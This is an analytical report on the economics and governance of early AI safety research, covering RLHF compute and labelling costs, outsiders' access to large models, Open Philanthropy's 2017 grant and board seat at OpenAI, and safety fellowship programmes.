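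Stiennon and colleagues didn't build that family of models themselves. They thanked Ben Mann, Tom Brown, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah for training and evaluating the pretrained models, and many others for the computing infrastructure. The safety team's headcount included none of these people. Mann and Brown left around the same time as Amodei, so that headcount understated what the lab lost.

OpenAI published the comparisons and code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models, so outsiders could study how people judged the summaries. But the release did not include the 6.7-billion-parameter model that gave the best results.

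### InstructGPT, 2021 and 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 itself, in work done largely in 2021. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often responded to an instruction with more text of the same kind instead of doing what the user asked.

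About 40 contractors supplied the feedback. They first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to learn to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt to learn from. The final reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and needed no new human labels. A 6-billion-parameter reward model was enough to train even the largest policy, and the team found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

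The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. When the answer was supposed to rely only on text the user had provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 per cent.

It was a limited success as safety research. The models still followed most harmful instructions and were no less biased than GPT-3. RLHF also made them worse on some standard tests, although the team recovered most of this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the last stage of training.

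The project also relied on customers, which outsiders did not have. Most of the prompts came from people trying earlier versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's website. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. The public collections contained many questions with short, easily checked answers, while 57 per cent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

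This comparison favours InstructGPT, because the test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers. An outside group could have paid people to invent prompts, as OpenAI did for the first InstructGPT models. The customers' prompts saved OpenAI effort and showed how people used the models, but RLHF could have worked without them.

### What the work cost

Published figures give a rough estimate of what a donor would have had to pay. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, but did not say which GPU they used. At the 2017 price of the K80 machine, the run would have cost about $8,000, but the K80 was an old and slow chip by 2020. At an illustrative $3 an hour for a newer GPU, the run would have cost about $23,000, and even at $10 an hour, about $77,000.

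The labelling probably cost more than the run. It took "thousands of labeler hours", and 5,000 hours at an illustrative $20 an hour would cost $100,000. A year of one researcher's time, at the illustrative $500,000 used earlier for DeepMind, would have cost more than the labelling and the run combined. These estimates leave out failed and preliminary runs, which can easily use more compute than the final one.

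Ouyang and colleagues reported that the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for its imitation stage and 60 for its reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the reinforcement learning used about 1.6 per cent as much compute as the pretraining.

If a GPU performs 0.03 petaflop/s in practice, a petaflop/s-day takes about 33 GPU-days, or 800 GPU-hours, and costs $2,400 at $3 an hour. The table uses these illustrative prices for everything except the Atari run, whose price comes from the paper.

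| Work | Amount of compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One Atari run, 2017 | 1 day on one K80 machine | $25, plus $36 for labelling |
| Reinforcement learning, 6.7-billion-parameter summariser | 320 GPU-days | $23,000 |
| InstructGPT, imitation stage, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | $12,000 |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning, 175 billion parameters | 60 petaflop/s-days | $144,000 |
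| Pretraining a 6.7-billion-parameter model | 93 to 140 petaflop/s-days (arithmetic) | $220,000 to $340,000 |
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | $8.7 million |

The compute estimate for pretraining a 6.7-billion-parameter model uses the common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, and the 200 to 300 billion tokens that Stiennon and colleagues reported. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same rule gives about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, very close to the published figure for GPT-3.

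The dollar amounts could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The ratio between fine-tuning and pretraining is more reliable because it comes directly from the InstructGPT paper. For every unit of compute that OpenAI's safety researchers used for reinforcement learning, the lab had already used about 60 to pretrain the model they started with. A foundation could easily have paid for the reinforcement learning, but pretraining would have cost more than twice Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the foundation would also have had to find a team able to do it.

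Access to a large pretrained model was therefore scarcer than the compute for fine-tuning it. This applies to research on large language models from about 2020, but not to theoretical work or to the grid world and Atari experiments, which started from untrained networks. The balance has since shifted, and a donor in 2020 could buy a far larger share of a lab's research compute than one could now. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024.

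### Who decided inside the labs

The best description of DeepMind's arrangements comes from its recruitment notice of May 2022. DeepMind told applicants that a researcher on its Alignment team could start a project by persuading a manager that it was worth doing and enough colleagues to join. The project had to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe about as much as the researcher's other options would. Many of the team's engineering projects used smaller models, and a few used the largest ones.

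The Scalable Alignment team had fewer projects and tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models available. It worked closely with the group that pretrained DeepMind's large language models. Its members also listed a 2021 paper on training Gopher, one of those models, among their work.

A small experiment at DeepMind thus seems to have needed little more than a manager's agreement. A large one probably also depended on cooperation with the pretraining group, though this is an inference from how the teams worked. The notice gives no rule for dividing compute between safety and other research. It was also meant to attract applicants, so there was no reason for it to dwell on requests that managers had refused.

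Senior leaders controlled resources at OpenAI, and the RLHF papers show that the safety teams received enough compute to train some of the largest models of the time. Harris (2021), in *AI alignment at OpenAI*, introduced Leike as someone who worked directly with GPT-3. Leike preferred experiments on real systems to pure theory and thought that much alignment research was not concrete enough. A researcher with his views had a strong reason to work inside a lab.

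According to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, by 2021 OpenAI ran clusters of 7,500 machines for GPT-3, the image models CLIP and DALL·E, and research on how models improve with size. If safety researchers used the same clusters, someone had to decide which work ran first, and a donor's money would not have determined the order.

Until the end of 2020, Amodei, who had come from safety research, had influence over decisions about compute and models. He told Fortune (2023) that he belonged to a group at OpenAI that believed unusually strongly in giving models more compute. His position may have helped the Reflection team obtain models and machines, but the papers don't show whether it did.

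More direct evidence of refusals comes from later years. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of its compute. People who spoke to Fortune (2024) said that OpenAI never kept the promise and that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs beyond its budget. Quartz, citing Fortune's sources, added that Mira Murati and other leaders took part in the refusals. This is consistent with senior management having made the decisions earlier too, but we can infer little from it about how often managers refused such requests before 2022, when OpenAI had no product as popular as ChatGPT competing for its chips.

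### What outsiders could reach

Researchers outside the labs had three main ways to use large language models before 2022. They could query OpenAI's models over the internet, fine-tune some of them the same way, or download models that other organisations had released.

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, a paid service that let customers send text to GPT-3 and receive its answers. People had to join a waiting list. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI employees had supplied the first names on the list, which favoured people in their own networks. Customers never received the model itself, so they could study its behaviour but not its internal workings.

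By the end of 2021 customers could also fine-tune GPT-3 through the API by uploading examples of the answers they wanted. This let outsiders, at least in principle, run the imitation stage of InstructGPT, but not the reinforcement learning stage, which requires updating the model repeatedly in response to scores from a reward model.

Outside researchers had partial substitutes. They could ask the model for many answers, score them with a separate reward model and keep the best. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used a related method, in which a person criticises a model's answer in words and the model revises it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the best revisions. Both methods require only generated text and fine-tuning on examples.

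Open models gave researchers more freedom but were smaller. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019. That year Google also released T5, which had a different design and up to 11 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, published GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and GPT-J with 6 billion in June. GPT-J was about as large as the reward model in InstructGPT and the best model in OpenAI's summarisation study, which had appeared nine months before GPT-J. No open model comparable to GPT-3 in size appeared until 2022. DeepMind offered no public access to Gopher.

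| Route | Largest model | Study its answers | Fine-tune on examples | Reinforcement learning | Look inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, from June 2020 | 175 billion parameters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning through the API, by the end of 2021 | 175 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open models, by June 2021 | 6 billion (GPT-J), 11 billion (T5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety staff at OpenAI | 175 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

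How much outsiders lost by working with smaller models depended on their research question. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested whether GPT-3 models of four sizes could remove offensive words from a sentence when given written feedback. The largest succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time. The next largest, with about 6.7 billion parameters, succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, and the two smallest about 1 per cent. A researcher who had only GPT-J could easily have concluded that the method hardly worked.

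RLHF, by contrast, was something researchers could study outside a lab, at least in its basic form. It greatly improved models of 1.3 billion parameters, and outsiders could already download models of that size in 2019. University researchers had used a similar method before OpenAI's summarisation study. As Stiennon and colleagues described in that study, Florian Böhm and others trained a reward model in 2019 on people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, then used it to train a summariser. OpenAI's version was larger and more careful.

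The lab papers therefore overstate the need for inside access in one respect. Researchers who have a huge model will use it, and their papers do not show which findings they could have obtained with a smaller one. They might well have discovered with a model the size of GPT-2 that too much training against a reward model makes the results worse. It was much harder to investigate from outside whether InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions carried over to other languages and to code, because that was a question about the largest models.

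### What a donor's compute money could have bought

At the illustrative prices above, $1 million would have paid for about 43 reinforcement learning runs like the one in the summarisation study, seven such runs on a model the size of GPT-3, or about 11 per cent of the compute for pretraining GPT-3.

Seven more runs could have been valuable to a seven-person safety team at OpenAI. But OpenAI could have paid for them itself, particularly after Microsoft's investment, so it would have been hard to tell whether a gift added runs or only replaced OpenAI's own spending. If the team was waiting for its turn on a crowded cluster, money would have helped only if management had agreed to rent more machines or to let OpenAI's model run on computers that the donor paid for. At DeepMind, which had Google's data centres behind it, there is even less reason to think a donation for compute would have changed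 anything.

The case for such a gift is stronger for OpenAI's early years, when it still depended on donations. But safety experiments were so cheap then that a lack of compute can hardly have limited them. Hiring another researcher would have helped more than paying for several thousand Atari runs.

Outside the labs, the same $1 million could have supported a complete research project. A university group could have spent $100,000 on labelling and $230,000 on ten runs with a model of around 6 billion parameters, leaving $670,000 for engineers and researchers. From June 2021 it could have used GPT-J. Before that it could have used T5 or the smaller GPT-2, or paid perhaps $220,000 to $340,000 for the compute to pretrain its own model. EleutherAI showed that a small group outside the leading labs could pretrain such a model, although it needed people with rare engineering skills. Releasing one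 also helps those who want to build more capable systems.

Outside groups needed OpenAI's permission to retrain GPT-3 or examine its internal workings, however much compute a donor funded. OpenAI could have let selected researchers run these experiments on its own machines, which would have taken little computing power. A donor who wanted more people to study the largest models would have had to negotiate for that permission or help researchers join the lab.

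## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI buy?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. It was general support, so OpenAI could spend the money on anything. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

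OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat instead. The grant page doesn't give the sum OpenAI had in mind or the research it wanted to do. The request suggests that OpenAI was willing to do more safety work if someone else paid, though it may have wanted help with work it was going to do anyway.

### The stated reasons

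Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making this grant so much larger than its others in the field. It wanted to be close to a leading lab in case transformative AI arrived early, and it was generally willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would prepare it for many possible futures better than paying for any single line of research. It also hoped to learn which interventions were worth funding and to get to know leading researchers.

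OpenAI's leaders seemed to share most of Open Philanthropy's values, but the two organisations had disagreed about openness. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks from AI or increase them, for instance if it became important to keep a breakthrough secret to prevent misuse. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but it expected new ones to arise and saw the two organisations' different starting points as a reason to work together.

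Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for detailed analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also offered to connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, but none of this committed OpenAI to hiring anyone.

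Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's. One instalment of $10 million equalled 35 per cent of OpenAI's expenses in 2017. The same instalment would have been 20 per cent of the $49.9 million in contributions that OpenAI received in 2018, and 30 per cent of the $33.6 million it received in 2019. The whole grant was about 22 per cent of the $137 million in cash that the nonprofit reported raising. Musk gave only a little more, $38 million according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

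### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, who later worked at OpenAI.

These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. It did consult other labs and safety organisations before deciding, and it disclosed the conflict publicly.

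The second reason is that the board seat added little to what Karnofsky could learn from OpenAI's safety team, but gave him access to the other leaders and a vote on matters outside the team's control, such as OpenAI's legal structure and the choice of its chief executive. A few months after the grant, the safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, and Karnofsky could already hear about their work at home.

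### The promised reviews

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It set three questions for follow-up:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree about the risks of advanced AI?

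A renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be significantly reducing the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it do so. In November 2025, more than five years after the term ended, the grant page still contained no review, though Open Philanthropy may have reviewed the grant privately. The second question has an obvious answer, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but outsiders have had to piece together an answer to the first.

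### The seat from 2017 to 2023

John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* traces the board's membership through tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020, after the grant's three years were over. He could not decide anything with his one vote, so his influence depended on persuading the other directors.

The first known test was OpenAI's plan to create a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who later became a director, relayed Altman's account of Karnofsky's reaction in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, she wrote that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman gave a figure of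 $100 million for the possible funding.

The account is third-hand, but it is the most specific public evidence of Karnofsky disagreeing with the lab's leaders. At the 2018 spending rate, $100 million would have lasted about two years, while OpenAI's leaders thought they needed billions a year. OpenAI set up the company in 2019 with Karnofsky still on the board. He may have influenced its terms, such as the cap on investors' returns or the nonprofit's control, but the email doesn't show whether he did.

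Another test came before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic, evidently Dario Amodei, had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. The report relied on three unnamed sources. If they were right, OpenAI's most senior safety researcher failed to get Altman removed even though the board included Karnofsky, whose job was to oversee safety. Karnofsky's family tie to Amodei may have made it hard for him to take part.

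Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. She had left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so he stayed on the board for most of a year after she joined a future competitor.

Helen Toner, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and before that at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to replace him. The dates and her career make this plausible, but he found no announcement confirming it. A commenter on the timeline argued that the agreement for a seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended a successor but had no right to appoint one.

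Three directors left the board in the first seven months of 2023, and nobody replaced them. On 17 November, four of the remaining six dismissed Altman: Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. If the decision needed a majority of all six, each of the four votes was essential. Altman returned within days (Hetzner 2024), and Toner resigned. She later accused him of repeated dishonesty and said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If her account is accurate, it points to a weakness in any plan to oversee a lab from its board, because outside directors depend on managers for information.

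It is unclear how much of this to attribute to the grant. If Toner did inherit her seat from Karnofsky, the $30 million helped create a board with the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. But employees, investors and Microsoft did not have to accept the board's judgement about who should run the lab, and their support for Altman outweighed that power.

### What insiders said the seat achieved

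Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, discussed Karnofsky's board seat in a forum thread in 2022 and 2023. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging other leaders to spend time on them. He gave no example of a decision this had changed. He said he was unsure what he could legally share, and that it is generally hard to know what a board would have done without one of its members.

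Another participant remembered a member of Open Philanthropy's staff saying that the seat had led to positive changes. She did not think the grant had been a mistake, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing the changes. This is a second-hand memory of a claim without details, but it is slightly better than no evidence because she apparently had particular changes in mind.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview. He said that much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions and that this had brought benefits, though he didn't name a decision he had influenced. He also said that OpenAI had set some important precedents. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world.

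Directors normally keep board discussions confidential, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there were none. But all three accounts come from people connected with the funder, and nobody outside can check them. Some events during Karnofsky's time fit their claims. OpenAI went from a safety team of two to at least four teams, and in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Amodei and Christiano were already at the lab and had their own reasons to want such changes. Without an account from someone who was present, it is impossible to separate Karnofsky's contribution from theirs.

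Some critics thought Karnofsky had used his board seat badly. In a comment on *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Wei Dai pointed to a 2022 exchange about whether OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Karnofsky had replied that he did not know and had not signed one himself. Dai thought he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI, or told employees earlier that they could bring such problems to him. Karnofsky had left the board by 2022, so he couldn't have demanded an answer then. But while he was a director responsible for safety and governance, he would have had good reason to ask about such agreements.

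### Was the seat overpriced?

Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat in return for its endorsement. When the grant was announced, some people considered the seat a bargain, since $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone deciding where to give or work would take it as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

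One reader doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders, plenty of funding and all the recruits it wanted. Ben Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers a year later, who would see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and its critics and assume that everyone agreed. Another reader suggested that OpenAI might have offered Karnofsky the board seat for free because it valued his advice, and had asked for money only to make it easier to refuse other organisations. Hoffman accepted most of this but thought it supported his explanation, because even a token donation would have made Open Philanthropy's support visible.

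A third objection was that the billion was only a pledge, so $30 million might be a large part of the money OpenAI actually had. The grant might also be a trial, with more to follow if the partnership went well. Ben Hoffman answered that the grant would then substantially enlarge an organisation whose work he believed increased the danger. If the money was trivial, he still objected, because in that case he thought Open Philanthropy had sold its reputation.

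Later figures show that most of the promised billion never arrived, and that Open Philanthropy gave 22 per cent of the donated cash rather than 3 per cent. The grant was therefore not a low price for a board seat, so the argument that OpenAI must have received something else in return fails. OpenAI could still have benefited from the endorsement, but a lab that needs cash has an ordinary reason to give a large donor a seat. Moskovitz compared the arrangement to a young company offering board seats to its main investors. He recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined.

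Some evidence suggests that the endorsement brought in recruits. Fowler cited conferences and job boards as evidence that the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI. In a separate discussion in 2023, a defender of the grant guessed that people with safety motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, a far larger effect than he attributed to the $30 million. He did not think the grant had brought most of them there. Still, his estimate would make the endorsement more important than the cash, as Ben Hoffman had feared, though for a different reason.

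### Did the money speed up OpenAI?

OpenAI worked mainly on capabilities, so general support for it was likely to produce more capabilities. Fowler argued that the grant was harmful if it brought AGI closer, and that it had helped OpenAI present its products as safer than they were. He also argued that the failure to remove Altman showed how little influence the grant had bought. He thought the people who recommended it should have no further part in AI safety decisions.

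One person replied that Open Philanthropy had made the grant for the sake of the partnership, not to speed OpenAI up. That is right about the motive, but it doesn't change the consequences. Another participant observed that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own", so it evidently did not regard the money as a cost. The first critic of Fowler pointed out that market prices in November 2023 had implied Altman might not return to OpenAI. If he hadn't, few people would call the board seat ineffective. A fair judgement of a risky investment should consider the odds at the time as well as the outcome.

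The accusation that the grant sped OpenAI up depends on what the lab would have done without the $30 million. Moskovitz addressed this in the forum thread after looking at messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of the for-profit company. Other early donors might also have given more. He saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant, and he hoped the grant had, if anything, slowed the lab down.

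OpenAI spent about $4.3 million a month in 2018. At that rate, the first two instalments, $20 million, would have covered nearly five months, and the full $30 million about seven. Without the grant, OpenAI might have had to seek investors in the second half of 2018 instead of early 2019. It would have got their money sooner, but with fewer results to show them, it might have raised less or had to accept worse terms.

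Another participant wasn't convinced that the effect would have been so mild. He compared research at the frontier to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance that any ball was a winner, meaning a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. More money buys more draws. The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

On these invented odds, OpenAI would have had a 75 per cent chance of success with all $137 million of its donated cash, and a 66 per cent chance with the $107 million it would have had without the grant. The grant would therefore have raised the chance of success by nine percentage points, a meaningful amount for a single donor.

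A former board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, rejected the comparison. In his experience, such a company could raise money with a good story and smaller achievements, without one spectacular success. He thought OpenAI would have needed only enough money to continue, and could have drawn on the rest of its founders' pledge. He was too optimistic about the pledge. OpenAI says that Musk withheld funding in late 2017, while he was negotiating for control of the planned company, and that Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations.

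That episode supports both sides. A rich backer filled the gap when another withdrew, as one would expect from Moskovitz's second possibility. But OpenAI needed the rescue in the same year that Open Philanthropy's grant began, so $10 million a year must have been useful, and Reid Hoffman would have faced a larger bill without it. Moskovitz is probably right that the grant did not decide whether OpenAI survived. As the donor, though, he had an interest in that conclusion, and the available evidence can't rule out that the grant modestly accelerated OpenAI's work.

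A separate question is whether a modest acceleration would outweigh a modest gain in safety. In the 2023 discussion, the grant's defender and his opponent weighed the two using numbers that neither had measured. The defender said he would gladly accept AI progress that was 0.001 per cent faster if OpenAI became 5 per cent more focused on alignment, but conceded that the true speed-up was probably far larger. His opponent thought a speed-up of 0.1 per cent would already do more harm than the 5 per cent did good, but was so unsure that a decent argument could have changed his mind.

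### How many researchers could $30 million have paid for?

OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, so the natural comparison is a grant of the same size for safety researchers. OpenAI's pay is unusually well documented because, as a nonprofit, it had to publish its highest salaries. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that in 2016 OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, more than $800,000. According to a copy of the article on dagblog, Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor on leave from Berkeley, received $425,000, and all three figures include signing bonuses.

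These were famous people in a year of fierce competition for staff. Goodfellow arrived in March and Abbeel in June, so a full year would have cost more, although the signing bonuses would not have recurred. Ordinary salaries were lower. OpenAI spent $15.4 million on pay and benefits in 2018, which is $280,000 for each of the 55 or so people who worked there in mid-2017. The lab had probably grown by 2018, which would make the true average smaller.

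| Yearly cost of one researcher | Basis | Researcher-years for $30 million | Researchers for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | Average pay and benefits, 2018 (arithmetic) | 107 | 36 |
| $425,000 | Abbeel's pay for part of 2016 | 71 | 24 |
| $500,000 | Illustrative figure used earlier for DeepMind | 60 | 20 |
| $800,000 | Goodfellow's pay for part of 2016 | 38 | 12 to 13 |
| $1.67 million | $500,000 plus a full share of OpenAI's other costs | 18 | 6 |
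| $1.9 million | Sutskever's pay, 2016 | 16 | 5 |

The $1.67 million row covers a researcher's salary and everything else the researcher uses. In its first year OpenAI spent over $7 million of its $11 million on pay and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*. By 2018 pay had fallen to 30 per cent of expenses, so each dollar of salary came with about $2.34 of other spending. Safety experiments cost little in those years and would not have needed a full share of the computing bill. The grant was therefore likely enough to fund between six and 36 researchers for three years, and 20 is a reasonable middle figure.

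General support bought much less safety research than that, unless it changed how OpenAI set its priorities. Two of 55 staff is 3.6 per cent. If OpenAI had divided the $30 million in the same proportion, about $1.1 million would have gone to safety, enough for roughly two researcher-years at $500,000 each. Even at the 10 per cent share that alignment researchers reached in 2022, it would have been $3 million, or six researcher-years. Open Philanthropy was in effect betting that Karnofsky's influence would be worth more than the other 54 researcher-years the grant could have paid for.

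The comparison assumes that OpenAI would have hired all 20 people, which is doubtful because it hired selectively and few candidates were interested in safety. Twenty more researchers would have increased the lab by more than a third and made its safety team eleven times as large. Hiring from DeepMind, or from university groups that Open Philanthropy also supported, would have taken researchers away from those groups. The money would have run out after three years, and OpenAI would then have had to pay the salaries itself or let people go.

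Supervision would have been an even tighter limit. Suppose each experienced safety researcher could train one newcomer a year, and each newcomer needed a year before training anyone else. Starting from Amodei and Christiano, the team could have grown to four people in the first year, eight in the second and 16 in the third. That is 2 + 6 + 14 = 22 more researcher-years than a team that stayed at two, and at $500,000 each they would have cost $11 million. Even this growth, much faster than the 37 to 39 per cent a year that DeepMind's much larger team later managed, would have left $19 million unspent.

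A smaller number of posts is more plausible, because OpenAI itself had raised the subject of safety funding. Five extra researchers for three years would have cost $7.5 million at the same rate, a quarter of the grant, and would have expanded the mid-2017 team from two people to seven. OpenAI might have hired some of the five anyway, so the grant might have added fewer. But OpenAI's existing safety payroll was so small that it could have saved very little by having a donor cover it. In the negotiation that gave Karnofsky his board seat, Open Philanthropy could have offered to pay for the five posts and still had $22.5 million to give as general support.

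## Could fellowships have added safety researchers to the labs?

A donor could have used fellowships to expand the labs' safety teams in two ways. A training grant pays people while they learn the skills a lab looks for, which increases the number of candidates but leaves the hiring to the lab. A funded place pays for someone to work inside the lab for a fixed term, which adds a post for at least that term, and the lab may keep the person afterward.

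Before 2022, outside funders paid for training, and the labs managed their own positions. None of the programs described below used earmarked donations to place a safety researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind.

### Training grants

Open Philanthropy's main training scheme was the Open Phil AI Fellowship, for doctoral students in AI and machine learning. Between 2018 and 2021, Open Philanthropy chose 30 fellows and expected to spend about $7.2 million on them, just under a quarter of its grant to OpenAI.

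| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 |

The figures for the first three years come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, *2019 Class* and *2020 Class*. For 2021, Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and about $1 million in funding but profiles five people. The table uses Good Ventures' figures for that year because they match the profiles. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

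The average fellow cost about $239,000. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees every year through the fifth year of the doctorate. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Fellows could work on any topic in AI and decide for themselves which research was most valuable. The 2018 class included Felix Berkenkamp, who studied how robots can learn without taking dangerous actions, and Noam Brown, who had helped create Libratus, the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker.

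The money rarely determined whether someone did a doctorate. Six of the seven fellows in the 2018 class were already doctoral students, and the seventh was about to start at Berkeley. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) invited students who already had funding to apply too. The fellowship was more likely to affect what the students worked on and whom they knew, since Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year. That could still have helped DeepMind, where Leike complained in 2018 that too few people with machine learning doctorates were excited about safety.

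But fellowships could not have helped quickly. Aditi Raghunathan, a second-year student when she joined the 2018 class, would have finished her fifth year in 2021. Michael Janner, who started his doctorate that autumn, would have finished his in 2023. Most members of the later classes could not have finished their doctorates before 2022.

The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, often for a year or less. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists $875,150 for 21 recipients, many of whom worked on other subjects, such as forecasting or biosecurity. Five individuals who were doing technical safety research or preparing for it received $130,000 in total. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study current AI methods and AI safety before starting a doctorate. Alex Turner, a doctoral student who supported himself by teaching, received $30,000 to spend more time on research. Three independent researchers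 received $30,000 each.

Of the five grants, Turner's most clearly led to research that would not have happened otherwise, because it replaced hours of teaching with hours of safety research. He had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team on ways to measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so a student could evidently contribute to the team's research without a position at the lab.

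The fund's managers chose the recipients by voting independently and then discussing the applications. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended Turner, doubted that this line of research would solve the central problems of alignment, but relied on the judgment of other researchers who had a higher opinion of it. He was least confident about Lummis, whom he did not know well, and would have liked more time to talk to them. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess the three independent researchers' results. The institute specialised in mathematical theory, so a good assessment from its staff would not necessarily have helped anyone pass DeepMind's coding interview.

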